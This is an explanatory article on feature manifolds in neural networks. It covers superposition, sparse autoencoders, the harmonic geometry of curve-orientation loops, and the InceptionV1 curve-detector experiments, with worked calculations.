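# Feature manifolds in vision models: finding them, measuring their geometry and following them through the layers

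## What a feature manifold in a vision network is

A feature manifold is the shape that a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, trace out as a property of the input varies continuously. One such property is the orientation of a curve. As a drawn arc rotates through a full turn, the activations of an image-recognition network change gradually and return to their starting values. In a space with one axis for each activation, they form a closed loop. Feature manifolds are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out what the network computes. Researchers in this field first looked for single neurons, and later single directions, that each represented one thing. Feature manifolds became a separate subject as researchers found properties that a single direction could not represent.

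### Layers, channels and activation vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights, called a filter, across the grid. At each position it multiplies the values under the window by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. Each filter produces one number per position, and these numbers form a channel, a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer's filters run over all the channels at once, so they can combine simple patterns into larger ones.

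An activation vector is the list of all channel values at one position. It is a point in activation space, which has one axis per channel.

The example that runs through this literature is InceptionV1, a network from Google that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. Its first five layers are small enough to study closely:

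| Layer | Filters | Grid | Channels | Typical patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | edges, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | edges, whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | several sizes | 28×28 | 256 | curves, small circles, textures |
| mixed3b | several sizes | 28×28 | 480 | larger curves, object boundaries, fur |

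The two "mixed" layers run filters of different sizes in parallel branches and join the outputs into one vector. In mixed3b, a single image gives 784 activation vectors of 480 numbers each. The five layers together have 1,056 channels, out of roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network according to the online journal Distill, whose "Circuits" articles examined InceptionV1 neuron by neuron.

### Neurons, features and superposition

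In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means a channel, since the same filter operates at every position. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, with or without a dedicated neuron. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used a working definition of a feature as a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but they warned against settling on any definition too soon.

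Some neurons in InceptionV1 match a feature, and the curve detectors are the best-known example. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had been unable to classify neuron 44 of conv2d1 until *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) broke its activity down into brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and complex edge patterns.

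The usual explanation is superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. This overlap causes interference: a feature that is present makes others look faintly present too. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two directions, where a ReLU sets the negative values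 to zero. Interference is less of a problem when features are rare, because they are seldom present together.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber neurons, inspecting the neurons one by one cannot recover them. The standard tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

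- encoder: f(x) = ReLU(Wx + c)
- decoder: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Each unit *i*, or latent, has a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ(x). The matrix W and the offsets b and c are learned along with the directions. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes activation, so that most latents stay at zero on any given input; λ sets the balance between the two. Training could reduce the activation penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long, so some versions fix each direction at length 1. Gorton instead multiplied each activation by the length of its direction. Her SAEs had two to eight times as many latents as input channels. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations.

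The ReLU rules out negative activations, so a latent can only add its direction in positive amounts. Its possible contributions form a ray from a fixed starting point, which fits a loop poorly.

### Intrinsic and embedding dimension

In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks flat from close up. A short enough piece of a circle resembles a line, and a small enough patch of a sphere resembles a plane. Researchers use the word more loosely for neural networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this usage "partly convention" and "partly hope", because researchers observe curved, low-dimensional clouds of points and take the strict definition as a working assumption.

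Two different numbers describe the size of a manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on it a point lies. The embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions that it spans in activation space. For the orientation θ of a curve the intrinsic dimension is 1, since one angle fixes the point, and the values form a circle because 360 degrees is the same orientation as 0. The simplest way to place that circle in activation space is

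m(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ),

which has embedding dimension 2. But a network might equally produce

m(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ, ½ sin 2θ),

where the last two entries go round twice for each turn of the curve. This is still a closed loop with one coordinate, yet no plane contains it, and its embedding dimension is 4. Further terms in 3θ, 4θ and so on, the higher harmonics, add two dimensions apiece without changing the intrinsic dimension at all.

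InceptionV1 represents curve orientation in a similar way. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, isolated the part of the activations that encodes orientation and found that the first three harmonics carried 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, each in its own plane. So one angle occupies at least six linear dimensions, and higher harmonics carry the remaining 11% of the variance. If the curve's radius varies as well as its orientation, the loop becomes a surface and the intrinsic dimension rises to 2.

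### Linear features with more than one dimension

Loops of this kind seem to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, on which much of interpretability rests. As Elhage and colleagues stated it, each feature has a direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and found that the papers differ in what they mean by it. If it means that every feature is a single direction, it has counterexamples, such as the circles in which language models arrange weekdays and months.

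Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy-models paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), a set of informal research notes, that the original statement had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thinks the second claim is the one that matters. It requires that the vector for several features together be the sum of their separate contributions, and that a stronger presence of a feature make its contribution longer without changing its direction. A feature can meet both conditions and have more than one dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the same point with subspaces. An invertible linear map takes lines to lines and *k*-dimensional subspaces to *k*-dimensional subspaces, so a feature of either kind can count as linear.

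Scaling does restrict the shape, though. Let m(θ) be the contribution of a clearly visible curve at orientation θ. A fainter curve at the same orientation should contribute a·m(θ), with *a* between 0 and 1. A line segment then connects each point on the loop to zero, and together these segments form a cone. (A flat circle centred exactly on zero gives a disc instead, and a bias can shift the tip away from zero.) The vector's direction, not its length, has to encode the feature's value. Otherwise, a faint curve at one orientation would produce the same vector as a strong curve at another. Intensity is a second coordinate, so the cone has intrinsic dimension 2, while the loop at fixed intensity has dimension 1.

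There is some evidence for cones in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find circles for weekdays, months and years in GPT-2. They applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a cloud of points varies along them. The top direction usually corresponded to intensity and the next two contained the circle, so they suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. Scaling does not always hold, however. Lee and colleagues list a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, which they class as non-linear.

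### One feature or several?

One can also describe a cone as infinitely many one-dimensional features, one per ray, and Olah allows that any multidimensional feature can probably be broken into one-dimensional ones. He thinks continuity would favour treating it as a single feature. For example, if a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle of weekdays is more than seven separate points. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model Mistral 7B and found that "very early on" a given day was represented closer to the day before, and "very late on" it closer to the day after.

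Engels and colleagues also proposed a statistical criterion. A candidate feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for sin θ, so the coordinates are far from independent, and because no straight line holds more than two of its points, which rules out the second kind of split. Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how irreducible they were, and their three circles came 9th, 15th and 28th. Because the test is purely statistical, it cannot show whether the model uses the circles.

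A circle on a plot is also not enough to establish a feature manifold. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The directions for the twelve months formed a ring, although each month was a yes-or-no feature, because January occurs more often alongside December and February than alongside August. By contrast, a network trained on modular addition forms a ring even though its inputs have no such correlations, because it encodes the sine and cosine of an angle that it needs for the calculation. Prieto and colleagues reserve the term feature manifold for this second kind of ring and suggest checking whether the arrangement mirrors what occurs together in the data. Their result also weakens the continuity test somewhat, because if a passage mentions both January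 and February, the sum of the two directions falls between them even without a continuous feature. The test is more convincing when only one value can be present at a time. This is easier to arrange in vision, where an experimenter can draw a single curve at any angle, including angles halfway between those that the known neurons respond to best.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues combined these ideas in a model that they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose that a layer has many feature manifolds M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. On any one input only a small set S of them is active, and the activation vector is

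x = Σᵢ mᵢ, for i in S, with each mᵢ a point on Mᵢ.

At a position where a reddish, furry edge bends to the left, *x* might be the sum of a point on the curve manifold, one on a colour manifold and one on a texture manifold. Each manifold has its own intrinsic dimension dᵢ and embedding dimension kᵢ. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the one-direction form of the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition occurs when the kᵢ add up to more than the number of channels. If each manifold had an embedding dimension of six, 80 of them would fill the 480 channels of mixed3b, and any more would have to overlap with those.

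The components of this mixture add together, whereas in statistics "mixture" usually means that each data point comes from one of several components. When two manifolds are active at once, *x* generally lies on neither, so a plot of raw activation vectors from photographs will not show a loop even if one exists. To see it, a researcher has to hold everything but the orientation constant or separate the summands. An SAE attempts this separation using only rays, and tends to cover one manifold with many latents, each active on a short stretch of it.

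How well the model fits real networks is an open question. Bhalla and colleagues say they do not claim that networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues adopt it as a hypothesis and add the assumption that each manifold has a low embedding dimension. A manifold with a low intrinsic dimension need not have a low embedding dimension, as the harmonics of the curve manifold illustrate. But Fel and colleagues expect training to favour low embedding dimensions, because manifolds that spread over many dimensions interfere with one another.

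### Feature manifolds, object manifolds and the manifold of natural images

The word "manifold" has two older uses that are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the manifold of natural images, which is a set in pixel space and involves no network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static, and the idea is that photographs of real scenes lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension within it.

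An object manifold is the set of activation vectors that all views or examples of one object or class produce. For teacups, it covers every cup from every side, in every light and against every background, so many properties vary along it at once. Researchers who study object manifolds mostly ask how easily a flat boundary can separate one from another, since a classifier has to do this. A feature manifold contains only one property's contribution to the activation vector, across many different objects. A photograph of a teacup is a single point on the manifold of natural images. In each layer, it adds a point to the object manifold for teacups. Wherever the rim or the handle bends, it also adds a point to the curve manifold, close to the points that a bicycle wheel or a dog's ear would give at the same orientation.

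## Theory: why a continuous property is represented on a curved shape

A layer has to keep the values of a continuous property far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them, but everything it represents has to share a limited number of dimensions. A manifold that bends through a few more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension is a compromise between separating the values and saving dimensions. For a circular property such as orientation, one can derive the shape of the manifold exactly under a few idealized assumptions, and its coordinates are harmonics (sines and cosines) of the property.

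### One axis, one direction per value, or a curve

Suppose that a layer has to distinguish 150 values of some property. The arrangement that uses the fewest dimensions is a single axis, with the values spaced along it like marks on a ruler. If noise requires neighbouring values to be a distance δ apart, the axis must be about 150δ long. The activation vectors would then vary widely in length, which is awkward for a network, particularly one that rescales them to a standard length. A weighted sum can also only rise or fall steadily along a line, so one ReLU unit in the next layer can respond to "more than 40" but not to "about 40". Orientation adds a further problem because it is circular, so an axis would have to cut the circle somewhere and place 1 degree and 359 degrees far apart.

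At the other extreme, the layer could give each value its own perpendicular direction. The next layer could then compute any function of the value with a weighted sum, but one property would take up 150 of the 480 channels in mixed3b. All values would also be equally far from one another, so changing the value from 40 to 41 would move the vector as far as changing it from 40 to 140.

A flat circle needs only two dimensions and suits orientation better than an axis does, but it places neighbouring values close together. On a circle of radius 1, a unit that responds only within 17 degrees of its preferred orientation has to detect a drop of about 4% in its input (cos 17° is 0.956), which a little noise would hide. Bending the circle through more dimensions makes it longer without moving it farther from its centre, so neighbouring values are farther apart.

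The extra dimensions also let the next layer compute more functions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a quantity *z* between 0 and 1. An arc in two dimensions is enough if the next layer only has to compute *z*. If it also has to compute *z*², *z*³ and so on up to *z*ᵖ by weighted sums, a curve that winds through *p* + 2 dimensions is enough. They treat this advantage as a working hypothesis about why networks bend their manifolds, and do not prove that training finds such curves.

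### Ripples in a counting task

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the capacity argument, though for a language model. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The activation vectors, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of its variance. A linear regression on the activations recovers the count very well (R² = 0.985), even though the curve does not lie along a single axis.

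Gurnee and colleagues then compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring counts had similar averages. For counts somewhat farther apart the similarity was negative, and at greater distances it became positive again. They call this pattern ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing. The corresponding bends in the curve are called ripples.

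Their explanation starts from an ideal in which each of 150 points on a circle is represented by a vector that is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others. This is possible in 150 dimensions. With only five, the closest approximation to the ideal similarities, in squared error, keeps the five strongest components of the similarity matrix. This causes ringing, in which the similarity between two points repeatedly rises and falls as they get further apart on the circle, instead of dropping to zero and staying there.

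They also built a physical model without prescribing the components. It has 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six-dimensional space, ordered in a ring. Each point attracts the six nearest on either side in the ring and repels the rest. The points move until they settle into a rippled loop, and the similarities between points show two rings. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction produces more ripples. In three dimensions the loop looks like the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell and colleagues had found for colours and dates.

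The rippled curves that Gurnee and colleagues describe as optimal are optimal only relative to the target set by the simulation's forces, which pull close neighbours together and push all other points apart. The simulation shows that these forces produce ripples when few dimensions are available. It doesn't explain why training should have the same effect as these forces, or how many neighbours the pull should cover.

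### Harmonics from evenly spaced tuning curves

A set of units with bell-shaped tuning curves is a more familiar starting point. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, worked out the geometry of such sets for neurons in the brain, and the same algebra applies to channels in a vision model.

Take N units with preferred angles αⱼ = 2πj/N, spaced evenly around the circle. All have the same symmetric tuning curve f, so unit *j* responds to orientation θ with

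rⱼ(θ) = f(θ − αⱼ).

To compare two units, multiply their responses and average over all orientations, each equally common. The result can depend only on the difference between their preferred angles:

Cⱼₖ = c(αⱼ − αₖ), with c(δ) = c(−δ).

Each row of the matrix C is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors, the vectors that it stretches without turning, are the same whatever the function *c* is. To see this, apply C to the vector whose entries are cos nαₖ, for a whole number *n*, and write δ for αⱼ − αₖ:

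Σₖ c(αⱼ − αₖ) cos nαₖ = Σ_δ c(δ) cos(nαⱼ − nδ) = λₙ cos nαⱼ, where λₙ = Σ_δ c(δ) cos nδ.

The sine terms in the expansion cancel because *c* is symmetric, which leaves the original vector multiplied by λₙ. The vector with entries sin nαₖ is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λₙ, so the two vectors span a plane. The principal components of the activations come in pairs, and each pair spans one of these planes.

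The tuning curve determines what the manifold does in each plane. Any symmetric periodic function is a sum of cosines, f(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos θ + a₂ cos 2θ + … Substituting θ − αⱼ for θ and expanding gives the activation vector

m(θ) = a₀u₀ + Σₙ aₙ (cos nθ · uₙ + sin nθ · wₙ),

where uₙ has the entries cos nαⱼ and wₙ the entries sin nαⱼ. As θ makes one turn, the vector goes round *n* times in the plane of uₙ and wₙ, on a circle whose radius is proportional to aₙ. The *n*th harmonic therefore carries a share of the variance equal to aₙ² divided by the sum of the squares of a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The constant term a₀ moves the whole loop without changing its shape. The number of units sets an upper limit, because N units have only N dimensions between them. Ten units have room for four complete harmonics, with one dimension left for a fifth and one for the constant.

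The ringing that Gurnee and colleagues saw follows from the same formula. In a very sharply peaked similarity pattern, all harmonics are about equally strong. Keeping five dimensions leaves the constant and the first two harmonics, so the similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is proportional to 1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ. This similarity falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 times its peak value near 104 degrees and rises to 0.2 times the peak on the opposite side of the circle.

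The formula also implies that turning the stimulus by an angle φ rotates the first plane by φ, the second by 2φ and the third by 3φ. One matrix can perform all these rotations, so a layer of weights could slide the whole loop along itself. This is a case of equivariance, in which transforming the input changes the representation in a corresponding way. The rippled loops of the physical model do not generally have this property. Gurnee and colleagues found it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an attention head slides the curve for the character count relative to the curve for the line width. Harmonics explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number.

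### A worked spectrum, and the effect of narrower tuning

A convenient bell-shaped curve for a circular property is f(θ) = exp(κ cos θ), where a larger κ makes the bell narrower. With κ = 4, the response falls to half its peak where cos θ = 1 − (ln 2)/4 = 0.827, which is 34 degrees from the preferred orientation, so the full width at half height is about 68 degrees.

The cosine coefficients of this function are aₙ = 2Iₙ(κ), where Iₙ is the modified Bessel function. For κ = 4, the values of I₁ to I₄ are 9.76, 6.42, 3.34 and 1.42. Their squares are 95.2, 41.2, 11.1 and 2.0, and the squares for all the harmonics add up to 149.9, so the first four harmonics hold about 64%, 28%, 7% and 1% of the variance. The first two together hold 91% and the first three 98%, so capturing 95% of the variance takes three harmonics, or six dimensions, even though the property has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

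The same calculation for a wider and a narrower bell gives:

| κ | Width at half height | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Dimensions for 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144° | 94.4% | 5.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 4 |
| 4 | 68° | 63.5% | 27.5% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 6 |
| 16 | 34° | 31.2% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 11.9% | 12 |

A narrow peak needs rapidly varying components, so its variance spreads over more harmonics than a wide peak's. De and Chaudhuri prove that, for Gaussian peaks that are narrow compared with the circle, the number of linear dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance grows in inverse proportion to the peak's width. They derive similar limits for other shapes from uncertainty principles, theorems showing that a function and its frequency spectrum cannot both be concentrated.

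*Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity* provides a direct check of this rule in a recurrent network with units tuned to head direction. It sorts those units by tuning width into seven groups of 11. As the tuning narrowed, the groups' effective dimensionality rose steadily, and so did the length of the path each group traced over a full turn.

De and Chaudhuri show that the number of linear dimensions needed to represent a property grows exponentially with its number of coordinates, or intrinsic dimension. In their example, broad Gaussian tuning to eight coordinates requires more than 600,000 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. Two coordinates, such as the orientation and radius of a curve, need far fewer, but the counts for each still roughly multiply if each unit's response is the product of one tuning curve for orientation and another for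 radius. A layer with a few hundred channels would not have room for many such manifolds with narrow tuning. This gives some support to Fel and colleagues' assumption that training favours low embedding dimensions, though a network could also reduce the number of dimensions by using fewer or more broadly tuned units.

### Distance along the manifold

Small harmonics matter more to the geometry than their share of the variance suggests. The angle between two neighbouring orientations is *n* times as large in the *n*th plane as in the first, so each harmonic contributes to their squared distance in proportion to n²aₙ². In the example with κ = 4, the third and fourth harmonics together hold 9% of the variance but account for 33% of the squared distance between neighbours. Discarding them as noise would preserve most of the overall shape but lose much of the resolution between neighbouring orientations.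 In the Anthropic notes of July 2024, Olah warned that what looks like noise after the first few principal components may be essential to the correct geometry.

Modell and colleagues prove a general result about these distances. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. For orientation, this is the shorter angle between two directions. They first assume that each value corresponds to exactly one direction in activation space and that the correspondence is continuous. It follows that the manifold has the same topology as the set of values, so a circular property gives a closed loop. They also assume that, for values close together, cosine similarity is a smooth function *g* of the squared distance d², with a negative slope at zero, so that similarity falls as the distance grows.

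The theorem states that the length of any path on the manifold then equals √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path through the feature's values. The reason is short. For two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

when *d* is small, since g(0) = 1. Every short step is therefore stretched by the same factor, and so is any path made of short steps. In the example with κ = 4, after subtracting the constant term, the factor is √2.67, or about 1.63. A flat circle of the same radius would have a factor of 1. The theorem concerns lengths measured along the manifold. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points can be misleading, because a rippled curve may bend back towards itself.

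Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on names of colours and dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They estimated distances along each manifold by following paths through nearby points. The distance between two dates was almost proportional to the number of days between them (correlation 0.97). The evidence for colours was weaker. The years lay in nearly perfect order along their curve, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. The prediction held for years, with a correlation of 0.99, only after the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2.

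That adjustment makes the result for years less convincing. Any smooth curve will pass the test if researchers can relabel its points by their distance along it, so passing is meaningful only when the scale is fixed beforehand. Modell and colleagues also had to reduce the text embeddings to a few principal components before the distances fitted, and they found clear structure in some of the components they had dropped. Drawn curves are a better test case because the angle in degrees provides a natural scale before anyone looks at the activations.

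### When a multidimensional feature cannot be split

If a manifold consists of harmonics in separate planes, one might ask why it should count as one feature and not several. The reducibility criterion of Engels and colleagues settles the matter for the ideal case. Stated precisely, a feature splits into two groups of coordinates, *a* and *b*, if they meet either of these conditions:

- They are independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing *a* says nothing about *b*.
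- They are a mixture: part of the time *b* is fixed at zero and only *a* varies, and the points from those times do not overlap with the rest.

The harmonics of an orientation manifold are perpendicular and uncorrelated but not independent. The first harmonic determines θ, and therefore all the other harmonics, while the second narrows θ to two values. The loop is not a mixture either, because a flat slice through a loop with K harmonics meets it in at most 2K points, so no stretch of the loop lies in fewer dimensions than the whole. By these criteria, the loop is a single feature even if it occupies several planes.

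For real data, Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin flat slab, whose half-width is a small fraction ε of the points' typical distance from its central plane. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest a feature that cannot be split. The circle of weekdays in GPT-2 scored 0.95 bits and 0.475, with ε at 0.1. By the same formula, a perfectly even circle would have a mixture index of about 0.22. The weekday score is probably higher because the points form seven separate clumps, and a thin slab can catch several at once. This is a weakness of the mixture index for properties that take only a few values in the data.

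### Symmetric data as a source of harmonics

The derivation assumed identical, evenly spaced tuning curves. A separate line of work attributes such regularity to the statistics of the training data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies simple models that learn a vector for each word from how often words occur near one another. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them. The table of these rates is therefore approximately circulant, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the learned vectors consist of sines and cosines. For a property with ends, such as historical time, they obtain an open curve whose frequencies are not whole numbers.

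The months still formed a circle when all their co-occurrences with one another were deleted from the Wikipedia statistics, because many other words, such as "ski", are also seasonal. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the proof to other symmetries, including the combination of rotation and reflection. It also measured how symmetric real data are. A perfectly cyclic pattern explained 87% of the variation in the co-occurrence of months, and a pattern with rotation and reflection explained 82% for musical chords in Bach's chorales.

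Both proofs concern words. The argument plausibly extends to images, since a curve can appear at any angle, but pixel statistics and the training of a deep classifier are more complicated. Harmonics alone also don't show that the data were symmetric. In an experiment on star surveys, *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) found that a penalty that only pulled the representations of similar stars together produced sinusoidal components, even for three surveys whose raw measurements lacked them.

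### Where real networks depart from the assumptions

Preferred angles in trained networks are not evenly spaced. Gorton found SAE latents for curve orientations that fell in gaps between the preferred orientations of InceptionV1's curve neurons. With uneven spacing, the matrix C is no longer circulant. The principal components then mix harmonics, the two dimensions of a pair can carry different amounts of variance, and the loop stretches where units are dense. De and Chaudhuri show that the harmonic spectrum remains a good approximation when there are many units at random positions, but a handful of detectors may be too few for the approximation to hold.

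Tuning curves also differ in height and width. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the units for higher character counts responded to wider ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues give this as the reason harmonics fell short of the principal components. Photographs are not symmetric under rotation, since horizons are level and most trees grow upright. An experimenter can sample every angle equally often when measuring the manifold, but cannot undo the effect of uneven training data on the model.

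These departures limit what the theory can predict for a given network. It takes the width of the tuning curves, and therefore the number of harmonics, as an input. If the spacing is irregular, one can still compute the components numerically from measured tuning curves, but no general formula predicts them. The harmonics that Fel and colleagues measured in InceptionV1 do not match those of exp(κ cos θ) for any κ. A curve of this form with the right ratio between the first two harmonics would put about 4% of the variance in the third, but the measured share is 12%.

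Units' tuning curves also can't be reliably inferred from the manifold's shape, because rotating activation space changes every unit's tuning curve but not the shape. A loop made of harmonics could therefore come from bell-shaped curve detectors or from units with much less orderly responses. Finding out which kind InceptionV1 has requires showing it curves and recording the responses of individual units.

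## Experiments with drawn curves: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curves, each at its own orientation, and their tuning curves are roughly bell-shaped. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used them as a test case for the claim that neural networks consist of features people can understand. Most researchers already accepted that early layers detect edges, but many doubted that neurons in later layers detect anything as definite as an ear or a car. Curves are more complex than edges but simpler than ears or cars, and they are easy to draw.

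The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four rest on how the neurons respond to images and three on the weights, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined in detail in *Curve Circuits*. The same group, then at OpenAI, expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons' responses but spent months on it.

### Optimized images and photographs

The group began with feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one neuron fire more strongly. This produced a curve every time, even when the procedure rewarded images for differing from one another. If a neuron had responded equally strongly to something else, some of those images would probably have shown it. The images also contained short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the group called combing and could not explain.

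Feature visualization shows only what a neuron responds to most strongly, so the group turned to ImageNet photographs and concentrated on neuron 379. It fires in about 11% of cases. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and stronger activations become exponentially rarer. Sorting image crops by this value gave a clear progression:

| Value before the ReLU | What the crops show |
|---|---|
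| Strongly positive | curves like the one in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | straight lines, no arcs, or curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | curves more than 45° off |

Many of the crops that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the group multiplied each mixed3a activation by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. The products show which parts of the image raised the neuron's value, and those parts were curves.

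Without seeing the activations, one of the researchers then sorted more than 800 crops by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The crops came in equal numbers from each band of activation, and the labels matched the bands well. Some crops labelled "unrelated" had activated the neuron, and many of these contained faint curves that the researcher had missed.

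Sampling each activation level equally hides how rare strong activations are. When the group weighted the crops by how often each level occurs, most of the images labelled as curves activated neuron 379 weakly or not at all. The group attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. It also calculated that images labelled as curves or imperfect curves contributed 55% of the neuron's average output. How purely the neuron detects curves therefore depends on how many of the labels behind the other 45% were wrong.

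### Drawing the stimuli

Photographs come without labels for orientation or radius, so the group wrote a program that draws arcs with any orientation and curvature. It recorded each neuron's response to the whole range and plotted the results as a heat map. The best of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neurons respond best to a radius of about 60 pixels but tolerate a wide range, and they respond partially even to straight edges, which are arcs of infinite radius.

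The active region of the heat map is roughly a triangle, because a neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A tighter arc of the same length contains more orientations. An arc 60 pixels long turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels and 115 degrees if its radius is 30. The triangle also has wispy edges, where a barely visible change in the drawing moves the activation by several standard deviations, and the group concluded that the neurons are fragile.

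To test whether edges at suitable angles are enough to activate the neurons without a curve, the group drew corners made of two straight lines. A neuron responded somewhat when either line matched a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The group then rounded the corner in stages until it became an arc, and the response grew with each stage. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The group describes the neurons as largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture, though they respond slightly more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

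### Radial tuning plots and the handover between neurons

The group introduced the radial tuning plot to compare all ten neurons at once. Direction from the centre represents the orientation of the curve, and distance represents the strength of the response. Each neuron appears as a petal, and the ten petals of mixed3b surround the centre. Curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b also have a weaker petal on the opposite side, which the group called an echo, but those in mixed3b do not.

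Rotating photographs gave the same result. As the group gradually turned images that activated one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead, until the family had covered all 360 degrees.

An idealized example shows how the handover works. Ten evenly spaced neurons would have preferred orientations 36 degrees apart. Suppose that each responds in proportion to cos 2δ, where δ is the angle between the curve and its preferred orientation, and stops firing at 45 degrees, in line with the sorted photographs. For three neighbours:

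| Orientation of the curve | Neuron preferring 0° | Neuron preferring 36° | Neuron preferring 72° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| 9° | 95% | 59% | 0% |
| 18° | 81% | 81% | 0% |
| 27° | 59% | 95% | 0% |
| 36° | 31% | 100% | 31% |

The first neuron's response of 81% could mean 18 degrees in either direction, and its neighbours' responses show which. The ten responses together trace a loop. By the formula for evenly spaced tuning curves, the loop's first three harmonics would carry 45%, 31% and 16% of the variance. Fel and colleagues measured 59%, 18% and 12%. An exact match would be surprising, because their figures cover more than these ten neurons and the real spacing is irregular.

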